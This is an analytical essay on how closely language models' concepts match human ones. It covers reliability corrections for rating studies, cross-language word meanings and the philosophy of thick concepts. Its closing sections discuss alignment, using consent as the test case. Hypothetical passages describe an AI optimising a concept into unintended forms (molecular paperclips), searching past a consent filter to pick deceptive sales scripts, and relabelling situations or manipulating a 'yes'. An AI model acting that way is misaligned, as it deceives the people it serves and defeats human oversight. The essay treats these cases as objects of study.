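On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77. It rated the grammar of a sentence about spending one's retirement savings on clean water for villages at 9.29. The closed models did not confuse morality with grammar, but some confused it with economic value. When a sentence mentioned a watch or clock, GPT-5.4 nano's ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.60 with actual prices and 0.46 with moral ratings.

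Moral content affected the models' ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price had little effect on their moral ratings. A researcher who looked only at the moral ratings would find almost perfect agreement with people and miss that these models understand "good" differently. Cho and colleagues reduced this effect by reversing the direction in the models' internal states that corresponded to morality.

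### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that compares evaluative words with concrete words using one method and the same models. Cho and colleagues come closest. They used one kind of rating for both morality and grammar, and the three models in the table agreed with people more on morality than on grammar. But they tested sentences instead of single words, and grammatical correctness is itself a kind of value. Their 17 actions also include extremes, such as donating a kidney to a stranger and selling fake cancer medicine, which make a high correlation easier to reach. They also tested the models on a concrete quality, the size of animals, but only to check that their changes to the moral direction didn't affect unrelated ratings.

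Scores from separate studies can't replace a direct test. GPT-5 scored 0.97 on moral scenarios and GPT-4 scored 0.86 on word pairs in SimLex-999, but the models, the questions and the spread of the items all differ. A direct test could use the odd-one-out task with thick words such as "cruel", "cowardly" and "stingy", and with concrete nouns that are equally close in meaning, such as "fork", "spoon" and "ladle". Each list would need its own human ceiling. Because all three thick words are negative, a model couldn't succeed on them just by telling good from bad.

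## How much of the gap is disagreement among people?

Disagreement among people explains almost none of the gap in free descriptions, where models do worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. It could matter because no model can agree with everyone when people disagree about a word. If people disagree more about "dignity" than about "spoon", a model could score lower on abstract words even if it had learned both kinds equally well. Individuals do seem to differ more over abstract words, though the evidence is mixed, but an average over 30 people is stable for both kinds.

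### How noise lowers a score

Suppose every word has a true average, the one we would get by asking everybody. Let V be the variance of these true averages from word to word (their average squared distance from the overall mean). Let E be the variance of individual people's answers around a single word's true average. The reliability of one person's answers is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between words:

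r₁ = V / (V + E)

Averaging over k people leaves V unchanged but reduces E to E/k, because people's deviations partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is therefore

rₖ = V / (V + E/k) = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

The last expression is the Spearman–Brown formula. Reliability is also the expected correlation between two separate panels of k people, which is how researchers usually estimate it.

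A model that gave every true average exactly would correlate with a panel at √rₖ, where rₖ is the correlation between two panels, because only the panel's averages contain error. The earlier calculations for direct ratings and emotion words use this limit. Chlapanis and colleagues instead use rₖ as the limit for a noise-free model, which is slightly too low.

### Applying this to free descriptions

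For their second description experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues had individual participants' answers, about 30 per word. They split each word's participants into random halves 1,000 times, correlated the halves, and used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full panel. The estimate was 0.909 for abstract words and 0.968 for concrete ones. Another table in the paper gives 0.920 for concrete words, but 0.968 is more likely to be right because a second estimation method gave 0.969.

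The first row of the table below comes from the paper, and the second averages the paper's scores for 21 models. The other rows are calculated from these figures.

| | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average of 30 people | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Models' average correlation with people | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Highest correlation a noise-free model could reach | 0.95 | 0.98 |
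| Models' average after correcting for noise | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Reliability of one person | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One person's correlation with the average of 30 others | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The correction divides the models' score by the highest score possible given the noise in the human ratings. It raises the abstract score by about 0.01 and barely changes the concrete one, so noise can't explain the difference of 0.19. Noise could explain it only if the human averages for abstract words had a reliability as low as about 0.30, which is little more than that of one person's ratings.

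The figures for one person come from running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards:

r₁ = rₖ / (k − (k − 1) rₖ)

This gives a reliability for one person's ratings of 0.25 for abstract words and 0.50 for concrete ones, or 0.28 for concrete ones if 0.920 is the correct panel reliability to start from. The variation among people is three times as large as the variation among words when reliability is 0.25, and equal to it when reliability is 0.50. Averaging over 30 people divides the variation among people by 30, which is why both panels are so reliable.

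Reliability depends on how much the words differ from one another (V) as well as on how much people disagree, so the lower reliability of abstract words doesn't mean that people disagree twice as much about them. If E is 3 for both kinds of word, reliability is 0.25 when V is 1 and 0.50 when V is 3. The abstract words may have lower reliability because their profiles are more similar. Each person also gives only a handful of clues per word, so their percentages are crude, and part of E would remain even if everybody had the same concept.

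The last row compares the average model with one ordinary participant, which the paper does not do. The model's correlation is lower than the participant's by 0.24 on abstract words and 0.27 on concrete ones. The similar gaps count against the claim that models' difficulty is specific to abstract words. But if 0.920 is correct, one person's correlation on concrete words falls to about 0.50, and the gap there is only 0.08. The comparison also favours the models, because averaging ten runs removes some of the chance variation that remains in one person's answers.

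The ceiling for the first description experiment looks too high. Chlapanis and colleagues had no individual answers from that experiment and estimated a reliability of 0.974 from published summaries. With ten people per noun, one person's reliability would have to be 0.79, three times the figure for abstract words in the second experiment. If it were 0.25 in the first experiment too, the average of ten people would have a reliability of 0.77, and a noise-free model could reach 0.88. The best model reached 0.375, so a large gap would remain.

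### Do individuals differ more over abstract words?

In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, Wang and Bi (2021) measured how much 20 adults differed in their understanding of 90 words. They compared people's judgments of how the words were related and the brain activity each word produced. By both measures, people differed more on more abstract words. How much they differed depended on how strongly a word's meaning was associated with language or with sensory experience, as we would expect if shared senses keep people's concepts of "banana" similar.

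Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, found the opposite in brain scans. The more concrete a noun was, the less alike people's patterns of brain activity were. Their conference poster covers 806 nouns and three groups of 44, 44 and 23 people. In a network of regions often linked to memory and inner thought, the correlations between concreteness and consistency across people ranged from −0.38 to −0.65. The effect remained after controlling for factors such as word frequency and the age at which people learn a word.

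This sample is much larger, but it doesn't overturn Wang and Bi's result for judgments, because participants in the scanner only rated how familiar each noun was. Abstract nouns might also produce a similar general pattern of brain activity in everyone, which would make people look consistent even if they meant different things by "dignity". Other evidence suggests that people also differ in how they represent concrete concepts. In *Neural Representations of Concreteness and Concrete Concepts Are Specific to the Individual*, people were scanned while they listened to four stories. Each listener's brain response to concreteness was stable from story to story but differed from other listeners' responses, while the response to abstractness was variable.

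*Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings* compared how individuals use words by building separate embeddings from the posts of 500 Reddit users, each of whom had written between 3.8 and 32.3 million words. Meanings differed substantially between users. A word's concreteness explained part of the variation, as did its social aspects and the diversity of its contexts.

### Telling disagreement from noise

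Two people who give different answers may have different concepts, or one of them may have answered carelessly. To tell which, researchers have to ask each person more than once. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people and assigned each one an animal or an American politician. Someone assigned "finch", for example, had to say whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person judged 36 pairs twice.

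People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were mostly not guessing. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. This figure needs some caution because it ranged from 33% to 62% between words. With two possible answers and about 90 people per word, simple agreement between pairs of people can't fall much below 50%, so the calculation must have been stricter.

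Their main analysis sorted people with similar answers into groups. It favoured a small number of groups, added more only if they predicted the answers better, and allowed for the inconsistency in people's repeated answers. They then borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area after catching only some of them. In its basic form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

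Here n is the number of people, S the number of groups observed, f₁ the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. Many groups with a single member suggest that a larger sample would reveal more groups. If 90 people formed eight groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 12 groups. Marti and colleagues added another correction and estimated that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants of meaning in the population.

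Participants in the study differed more in their answers about politicians than about animals. Both are visible things, so the study can't show whether abstract words vary more than concrete ones. It does show that a stable average for a concrete word can hide real differences between people. Participants also overestimated how many others would answer as they did.

### Word meanings across languages

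If the senses keep people's meanings for concrete words similar, words such as "branch" should also have similar meanings across languages. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, tested this with 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using embeddings learned from each language's Wikipedia. For each word, they took its nearest neighbours in one language, translated them, and correlated the word's similarities to those neighbours in the two languages. The nearest neighbours of "beautiful" in English are "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.51 to 0.55. The French equivalents are only 0.20 to 0.32 similar to "beau", which lowers the word's alignment score.

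Concreteness had no significant effect (p = 0.33). The words that matched best were numbers, words for time and words for close relatives, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. English words scored 0.53 on average when the researchers compared two collections of English text. Numbers and family terms are tightly structured. English and Spanish both count in tens, so "five" relates to "ten" in nearly the same way as "cinco" does to "diez". This structure may keep meanings more consistent across languages than a visible object does.

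Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, reached a different result with 35 languages. They divided 10,000 words into ten bands by concreteness and found that the more concrete bands matched better across languages. The correlation between a band's concreteness and how well it matched was 0.82 for Wikipedia and 0.78 for English essays by 38,500 learners with different first languages, where no words had to be translated.

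Lewis and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Thompson and colleagues to the choice of words and comparisons. They sampled words at random and compared each with both near and distant words, while Thompson and colleagues used a fixed list and looked only at each word's 100 nearest neighbours. Both results could therefore be right. Most languages may separate foods from body parts in similar ways, which would raise the score for concrete words. They may still differ in what they associate with a feather. The correlations Lewis and colleagues report are also based on ten bands, and averaging over many words hides how much individual words depart from the trend.

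Both studies compare patterns in text, not people's judgments. Thompson and colleagues' scores correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar 201 Dutch and English translations were. Thompson and colleagues also found that languages spoken in more similar cultures had more similar word meanings, so a model's agreement with people may depend on which people researchers ask.

### Several senses and varied contexts

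People can also seem to disagree when they have different senses of a word in mind. "Field" can mean a field of flowers or a field of research, and Bolognesi reports that people rate the concreteness of such words much more consistently when a sentence makes the sense clear. Across languages, Thompson and colleagues found lower scores for words with several meanings, such as Hungarian "hét", which means "seven" and "week".

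Even words with one main sense can appear in many kinds of context. Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli found that the words around an abstract word are more varied in meaning than those around a concrete one. Somebody asked about "justice" might think of a trial, a pay dispute or a quarrel between children. *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words*, a review of research on patients with language impairments, suggests that this variety is one reason abstract words are harder to understand. The reader has to choose a meaning that fits the context, and a word shown alone has no context.

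In the description experiment, which had about 30 people per word, the instructions were to describe the word's most common usage, the one that came to mind first. This should have reduced the problem, but different usages come to mind first for different people, and repeated runs of one model may miss usages that occur to only a minority of people.

The misleading averages in the middle of the concreteness scale also affect a model's score. Suppose 15 people take "side" to mean a surface and rate it 5, and another 15 take it to mean one aspect of a problem and rate it 1. A model that rated it 3 would match the average exactly but disagree with every rater.

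The glossary *What we mean when we say semantic* states that raters agree well about the concreteness of most words and that separate rating studies also agree. Raters could still disagree about words such as "side". Two studies will get the same average if the same share of people in each has the physical sense in mind, so agreement between studies doesn't show that individual raters agreed.

### Disagreement about value words

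People might seem to differ most about values, and some ratings appear to support this. Of the 14 qualities in the rating experiment of Chlapanis and colleagues, people agreed least about polarity. Its reliability was 0.62 for about 24 people, which works out at only 0.06 for one person, compared with 0.30 for one person rating visual form.

The wording of the question is a more likely cause than a deep disagreement about what is good. People had to rate how strongly they related a word to polarity, and it isn't obvious whether "torture" should score high because it is strongly negative or low because it isn't positive. When another study asked people directly how good or bad things were, GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.93. No model's correlation with human averages can be expected to exceed the square root of their reliability, so the averages in that study must have had a reliability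 of at least about 0.86.

As with the caged parrot, people may also disagree about which cases a value word fits. In the second experiment by Marti and colleagues, people judged whether various qualities applied to the animals and politicians. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that they disagreed about whether seals are graceful and whether Donald Trump is interesting. But most agreed that he is not humble, so disagreement about evaluative words depends on the case as well as the word.

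A word and its translation can differ in how positive they are. Thompson and colleagues give the example of "impressed", which is clearly positive in English, while the Italian "impressionato" is more negative. Translations can also differ in which meaning comes to mind first. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* found that Mandarin speakers interpreted "equality" more in its mathematical sense and less in its social sense than English speakers did. The samples were small, and the difference may come from the particular words chosen as translations.

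Marti and colleagues note that public disputes often depend on the meaning of terms such as "equity" and "peace". None of these studies compares value words with neutral abstract words such as "theory", so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from values and how much from abstractness.

### What should a model match?

Suppose half of a group rates a tax as very unfair (1 out of 9) and the other half rates it as very fair (9). A model that answers 5 has a mean squared error of 16, and a model that answers 9 has one of 32. Scoring against individual ratings therefore favours the first model, even though nobody in the group answered 5. Marti and colleagues cite an older warning that the "average person" may not resemble any actual participant. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts objects that published norms assume individual differences average out, and argues that researchers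 should study those differences.

The average is still the right target for predicting a table of norms. A translator or a court usually needs the usage of one community. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court used the ordinary meaning of "vegetable", not the botanical one, to decide whether a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes. A model that reproduced the full range of opinions would have been little help in that case, but it would be more useful for finding out whom a policy might offend.

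A model can match the spread of people's answers without reproducing their different concepts. Half the group might always rate the tax 1 and the other half always 9, or every person might be torn and answer 1 or 9 at random. Both groups produce the same spread, but only the first contains two settled views. For this reason, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) warns that variation across a whole population can be a poor measure of differences between individuals' concepts.

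Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, show how to separate the two. They had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 qualities, five times each, and divided every rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + noise

The "word" part is the rating pattern common to all the models, and the "model" part is one model's tendency to rate everything high or low. The "word × model" part is a model's consistent departure from the others on a particular word. It accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, but only 4.8% for valence. For morality, some models gave substantially harsher ratings overall than others. These differences may not correspond to differences between groups of people, so pooling several models is no substitute for asking people with different views.

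The same method would work on people if they rated the same words more than once. Most norms include only averages and standard deviations, so researchers can't use them for this. Kelly and colleagues released their participants' individual answers, so researchers could already check whether a model's descriptions resemble those of some participants much more than others.

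## Does agreement about objects carry over to the concepts alignment needs?

Agreement about objects is weak evidence that a model has the value concepts alignment needs, and even weaker evidence that it would act on them. The optimistic argument works only if human values, or the concepts needed to state them, are among the concepts that different learners share. Whether sharing them is enough depends on which concepts engineers want a system to use and for what. Consent is a useful test case because doctors and courts rely on it every day, yet people still argue about what counts as consent.

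### Which concepts does alignment need?

The most ambitious target for alignment is human values as a whole. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, describes values as abstract, changeable and sensitive to context. It argues that a single mechanism probably could not align a system with them, and recommends regular monitoring throughout the system's life. If values change, a model that captures them correctly today could be out of date later.

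Engineers often simplify the target to a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much a person values it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and works out which numbers would explain the behaviour. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), this forces a hierarchy of values onto a single scale and loses information about how those values are connected. Suppose two people rate jogging 7 out of 10, one because it keeps her fit and the other because he runs with friends. If they have to give it up, she might take up swimming, while he might join a card club. Matching both ratings perfectly would not let a model predict this. The same objection applies to ratings of how moral an act is, on which models agree with people very closely.

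Engineers could also aim lower and ask a system only to be honest, respect consent and stay within the authority people have given it. These concepts depend largely on facts about what somebody said, knew or believed. A company can write down which accounts an assistant may open, so people can settle many disputes about authority by checking the record. Consent is harder to settle because a patient's agreement to an operation counts only if she understood it and was free to refuse, and people disagree about how much understanding and freedom is enough. Still, people with opposite politics would probably agree that a patient who signed a form while half-conscious did not consent, while they are less likely to agree about what makes a society just.

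Another option is a broader category that is easier to learn. Arbital's *Value-laden* discusses a system that should minimise its side effects or check them with people. The effects people care about have an irregular boundary, but the category of all effects includes them and may be much simpler to describe. The equivalent for consent would be to stop at any sign of pressure, confusion or missing information. That would prevent most violations but also most operations, since hardly any patient knows everything about a procedure.

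### Why might convergence stop at objects?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave a reason why agreement about objects may not carry over in his August 2008 essay *Unnatural Categories*. Some categories are useful to anyone who wants to predict the world. If purple, egg-shaped objects are nearly always flexible, grouping them together helps any learner predict the next one. Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on what one values. He imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing in hospital. Both destroy organs, but people would call only the brain poison fatal, because they care far more about the brain. MinibearRex, in *Seq Rerun Unnatural Categories*, writes that such categories are part of the reason it is so hard to teach morality to a computer.

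Consent is partly natural in this sense. Any learner could find signatures useful to detect, because they predict whether an operation will go ahead. But if the doctor left out a risk, whether the signature still counts as consent may depend on whether the risk was one in a million or one in twenty. No sharp change in the world marks the point between them where consent fails, and people draw that line according to how much they value a patient's right to decide.

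Categories of objects can depend on human concerns too. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, remark that tin openers are physical objects "but their grouping escapes physics". Tin openers are grouped by their use, yet models agree well with people about tools. A learner that had never encountered people might not need the category, but a language model has to predict sentences in which people open tins. It also has to predict court reports, medical guidelines and arguments about who agreed to what, so what people count as consent is part of its data too.

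This reply weakens premise 1 of the optimistic argument, the claim that the world itself leads different learners to the same concepts. If a model learns about consent from what people write, we should expect less agreement on cases that people have rarely discussed, such as new ways of using someone's voice or medical data.

### Do value words follow a descriptive pattern?

Philosophers have long debated whether the things an evaluative word applies to share anything that can be described without evaluating them. The shapelessness thesis is the claim that they don't. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* discusses the passage by John McDowell that is usually cited as its source. McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in value unless they also differ in some descriptive way. But he argues that however many cruel acts we describe, there may be no purely descriptive way to group just those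 acts together. Väyrynen quotes another philosopher's example, in which kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while inflicting pain during a spinal tap is not. Similarly, a nod to a barber and a signature on a mortgage can both be consent, while the same signature obtained by threats is not.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern. They point out that descriptive information changes moral verdicts. We may think somebody was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that it also caused many deaths.

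Their main argument, as Tsu (2012) sets it out in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, starts from the fact that people learn a word from a finite number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. To do this, people must have picked up something that the examples share, even if it is very complex or takes the form "A or B or C". If right acts had nothing descriptive in common, people's consistent use of the word "right" would be incredible. If this argument is sound, a model could in principle learn the same pattern from the many examples in its training text.

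Tsu raises four challenges to it, which don't all matter equally for machines. One is that people couldn't learn a very complex pattern, but nobody has been able to state a simple one. This is less of a problem for a model, which can store patterns far too long to write down. Tsu also cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. Perhaps people learn what typical birds are like rather than a property common to all birds, or they may learn rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. A model that learned about consent in either way would be least reliable in unusual cases.

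The remaining challenge is McDowell's view that people apply such words consistently because they share a way of life, including a sense of what is funny, outrageous or important. Tsu describes an elderly man in colourful clothes who dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. An outsider could watch several such performances and notice what they had in common, but still not understand why they were pious. A language model is better placed than this outsider because its training text includes people explaining the point of such customs.

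Väyrynen doubts that the problem is specific to values. Even "horse" and "red" are hard to define without using the word itself or an equivalent. If models can learn "horse" without a definition, the lack of one for "cruel" is no special reason to expect them to fail to learn it. He also argues that many value words follow a clearer pattern once the context is fixed. A millionaire has to give more than a pauper to count as generous, but within either context there may be a definite threshold. Likewise, a surgeon has to tell a patient more than a barber has to tell a customer to get informed consent, and a hospital can set a standard that most signed consent forms clearly meet or fail.

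Neither side has settled whether a descriptive pattern exists. McDowell claims only that there may not be one, and Väyrynen has found no direct argument against one. Even if a pattern exists, a model may have learned it too roughly to be trusted with decisions.

### Do human-like similarities help a system learn values?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether shared concepts lead to shared values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were, and another 200 to rate each action from 0 to 100 on qualities such as fairness, honesty and loyalty. They also used each of 20 language models to measure how similar the actions were.

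They then gave each table to a simple learning program that could not change it. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received a reward close to people's average rating of that action. Afterwards, it chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

The program predicts the value of a new action from its similarity to the ones it has tried. In the simplest case, with two known actions that are equally similar to the new one, the formula is

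predicted value = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the values of the known actions, s is how similar each is to the new action, and t is how similar they are to each other. In an invented example, people rate reading a friend's diary without asking and taking her car without asking at −2 each, where 0 is neutral. The new action is posting her photo after pestering her until she agrees. If people's similarities are s = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the prediction is −1.6. A model that gave more weight to the fact that she agreed might put s at 0.2, which would move the prediction to about −0.5. An equally large error in t changes the prediction less, to about −2.2 when t = 0.1 and s = 0.6.

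The table gives the correlation between how human-like the models' similarities were and how well the program's choices scored on the new actions.

| Quality | Similarities between all actions | Similarities between known and new actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.631 | 0.770 |
| Loyalty | 0.598 | 0.747 |
| Compassion | 0.533 | 0.691 |
| Honesty | 0.405 | 0.601 |
| Fairness | 0.353 | 0.573 |
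| Enjoyability | 0.225 | 0.496 |
| Difficulty | −0.241 | −0.063 |

More human-like similarities correlated with better choices for nine of the ten qualities in the study. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because people's abilities vary so much. Similarities between known and new actions mattered most, as the formula suggests. When Wynn and colleagues gradually moved the models' tables towards the human one, the program's results improved for every model, which is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations.

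The correlations are less certain than they look, because they come from only 20 models. With 20 data points, a correlation of 0.353 could easily arise by chance. Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for most of their results, so they must have counted repeated runs of each model as separate data points.

The study also suggests that agreement about words carries over only partly to actions. GPT-4 came closest to people's judgments of actions, but its correlation with them was only 0.396, compared with 0.86 for its ratings of word pairs in Trott's study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4 judged how related the actions were, while people judged how similar they were. People may also have agreed less with each other about actions than about words.

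Even when the program used people's own similarities, it did not always choose well. It chose an unfair new action in about 3 rounds out of 1,000 but an uncompassionate one in about 410, possibly because the list contained few compassionate actions. The ten qualities did not include consent, and all the ratings came from English speakers in the United States. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient.

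### What did the person understand?

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems must share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can align their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by walking through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knew will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

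The researchers turned this situation into a set of mazes and compared two programs. One program inferred only the walker's preferences, R, from the route, ζ. The other inferred R together with T̃, the walker's own picture of which moves were possible:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

This program looks for the combination of wishes and beliefs that best explains the route. In the hardest case, the walker didn't know about the shortcuts and reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The program still identified the preference, while the one that ignored beliefs gave a wrong answer with high confidence. A hundred people watched the same routes, and their conclusions were much closer to those of the program that considered beliefs.

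The researchers also calculated how much performance a system could lose by ignoring beliefs. The loss is at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

where R_max is the largest possible reward, d measures how far the person's picture differs from reality, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this limit 110 times larger. A mistake about somebody's beliefs can therefore be especially costly when a system plans far ahead.

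Consent raises the same problem. A patient who signs a form without knowing that a scan is optional hasn't shown that she wants the scan. A system that considers only the signature will infer that she wants it, though she may not. But the mazes test beliefs about physical routes, so they can't show whether a program could judge how much understanding is enough for consent.

### What changes when a concept becomes a goal?

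Yudkowsky argues that a concept can work well for sorting things and still fail as a goal. Suppose engineers train an AI to recognise paperclips and reject near misses such as staples, check that it sorts new objects correctly, and then have it make as many paperclips as possible. It might fill the universe with molecular paperclips, which were missing from its training examples because nobody had thought of them, and which people might not have counted as real paperclips. If so, even for objects, close agreement on everyday examples doesn't guarantee that a concept is safe to use as a goal.

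An invented example shows why a high score gives little protection. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible sales scripts, half of which obtain real consent and half of which trick people. A model classifies all the honest scripts correctly and misclassifies only five of the tricks as consent, so it is right 99.5% of the time. If the company picks one of the 505 approved scripts at random, the chance of using a trick is about 1%. But suppose the tricks bring in more signatures than the honest scripts. If the company picks the approved script with the most signatures, it will always choose one of the five tricks, even though those errors barely lower the model's average score.

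One answer is to keep asking people. In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002), Yudkowsky saw no great difficulty in goals made up of highly abstract categories, as long as these had known links to concrete ones and people could correct the system, even with just a yes/no button. By 2008 he was more doubtful, because a system told to do whatever people say "yes" to would need the right concepts of asking, of the person it asks and of saying yes. This becomes circular when the system is asking people in order to learn the concept of consent. It could choose when to ask and what to leave out, and whether that "yes" counted would depend on what consent means.

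*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* distinguishes between caring how well a model predicts particular facts and caring about features of the model itself. Applied to consent, this means a system should aim at what the patient understands and wants, not at applying its own label "consent" to the situation, because it could achieve the latter by changing the label.

A system could do an ordinary job and use the concept of consent only to rule out certain methods, stopping to ask in doubtful cases. This is safer than maximising consent, but the sales company used the model as a filter in almost this way and still ended up with a trick. The filter helps only if the system doesn't search too hard among the options that pass it.

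### Knowing what consent is and respecting it

A con artist may understand consent better than his victims do. He knows what kind of agreement a court will accept and uses that knowledge to get signatures from people who misunderstand what they are signing.

On the account of kindness McDowell gives in a paper on virtue, the con artist lacks something that a kind person knows. A kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires, and that requirement is their reason for acting. Non-cognitivists, whom McDowell opposes, think a thick concept has separate descriptive and evaluative parts, so someone can master the description without sharing the evaluation, according to Croom in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*. Engineers face the same difficulty on either view, because being able to predict which agreements people will accept as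 consent wouldn't make a model respect consent any more than it makes the con artist respect it.

Two of the chatbots that Khamassi and colleagues tested drew up a schedule for the servants holding the canopy. They may have shown a mild form of this gap, or they may have failed to identify dignity as an issue. The program that Wynn and colleagues tested couldn't show such a gap, because people's ratings were its only reward and it had no competing goal.

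Engineers can sometimes make a model use a concept it represents. When Chlapanis and colleagues strengthened an emotion feature in Gemma, the model mentioned feelings more often. Making a model respect consent would be harder, because it would have to do so in the right cases, including when violating consent would help it finish its task.

Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against language models than against learners in general, because language models learn from text in which people have already drawn many of the boundaries. It remains strong for cases that nobody has written about and for systems that search hard for whatever scores best. The optimist can reasonably expect a capable model to have a usable concept of consent. That helps, because engineers can't make a system act on a concept it lacks. But they would still have to make it act on this one, and a system with other aims could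 use the same concept to obtain a "yes" that only looks valid.
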